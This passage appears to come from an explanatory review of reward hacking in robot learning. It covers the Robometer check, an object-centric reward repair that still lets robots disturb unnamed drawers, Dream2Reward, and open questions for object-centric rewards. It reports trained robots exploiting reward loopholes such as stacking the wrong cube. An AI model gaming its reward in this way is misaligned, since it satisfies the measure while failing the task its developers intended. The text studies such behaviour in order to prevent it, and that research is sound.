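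Luo and colleagues turn the theory into a check that needs no training. They run the starting policy, label the outcomes, and see whether the wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they could replace. The check correctly predicted whether the problem would grow in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a similar cube nearby. Training with Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in the arrangement the check had flagged, and eliminated the error in two other arrangements. However, someone has to think of a failure before they can label it and run the check.

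The modified Robometer prevents a robot from earning reward for changing the wrong object, such as opening the wrong drawer. After each simulated attempt, the software returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the video again and scores the new version. The reward is more object-centric as a result, since it depends only on the robot and the named object.

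However, the repair doesn't protect the other objects. The share of attempts, including successful ones, in which the robot opened the upper drawer was 4.7 percentage points higher after training with the repair than before, and 5.0 points higher with the simulator's measure. Both increases barely exceed the margin of error, but they are what one would expect from a reward that leaves out the other drawers. Leaving objects out of a reward can thus both close a loophole and permit a side effect.

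*Dream2Reward* predicts how the video should change next in a successful attempt, then scores the actual change by how well its direction and size match the prediction. The paper reports less reward hacking than with rewards that estimate overall progress, but this method also works from whole images.

No published study appears to have tested whether robots exploit object-centric rewards less often than pixel-based ones. Protopapa and colleagues compare how well robots perform when trained with GORDON and with the pixel-based XIRL, but they don't compare the loopholes the robots find. The simulator's measure in the drawer experiment is a kind of object-centric reward, but the same measure also defines success, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a loophole in that reward.

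Object-centric rewards may have an advantage, because if the reward depends only on the middle drawer's position, opening the upper one can't raise it. But with real video, the software first has to identify the right drawer. GORDON's object classes wouldn't help, since all three drawers belong to the same class. A useful test would repeat the drawer and stacking tasks with object-centric rewards calculated by a real detector and tracker, and record what happened to every other object in the scene.
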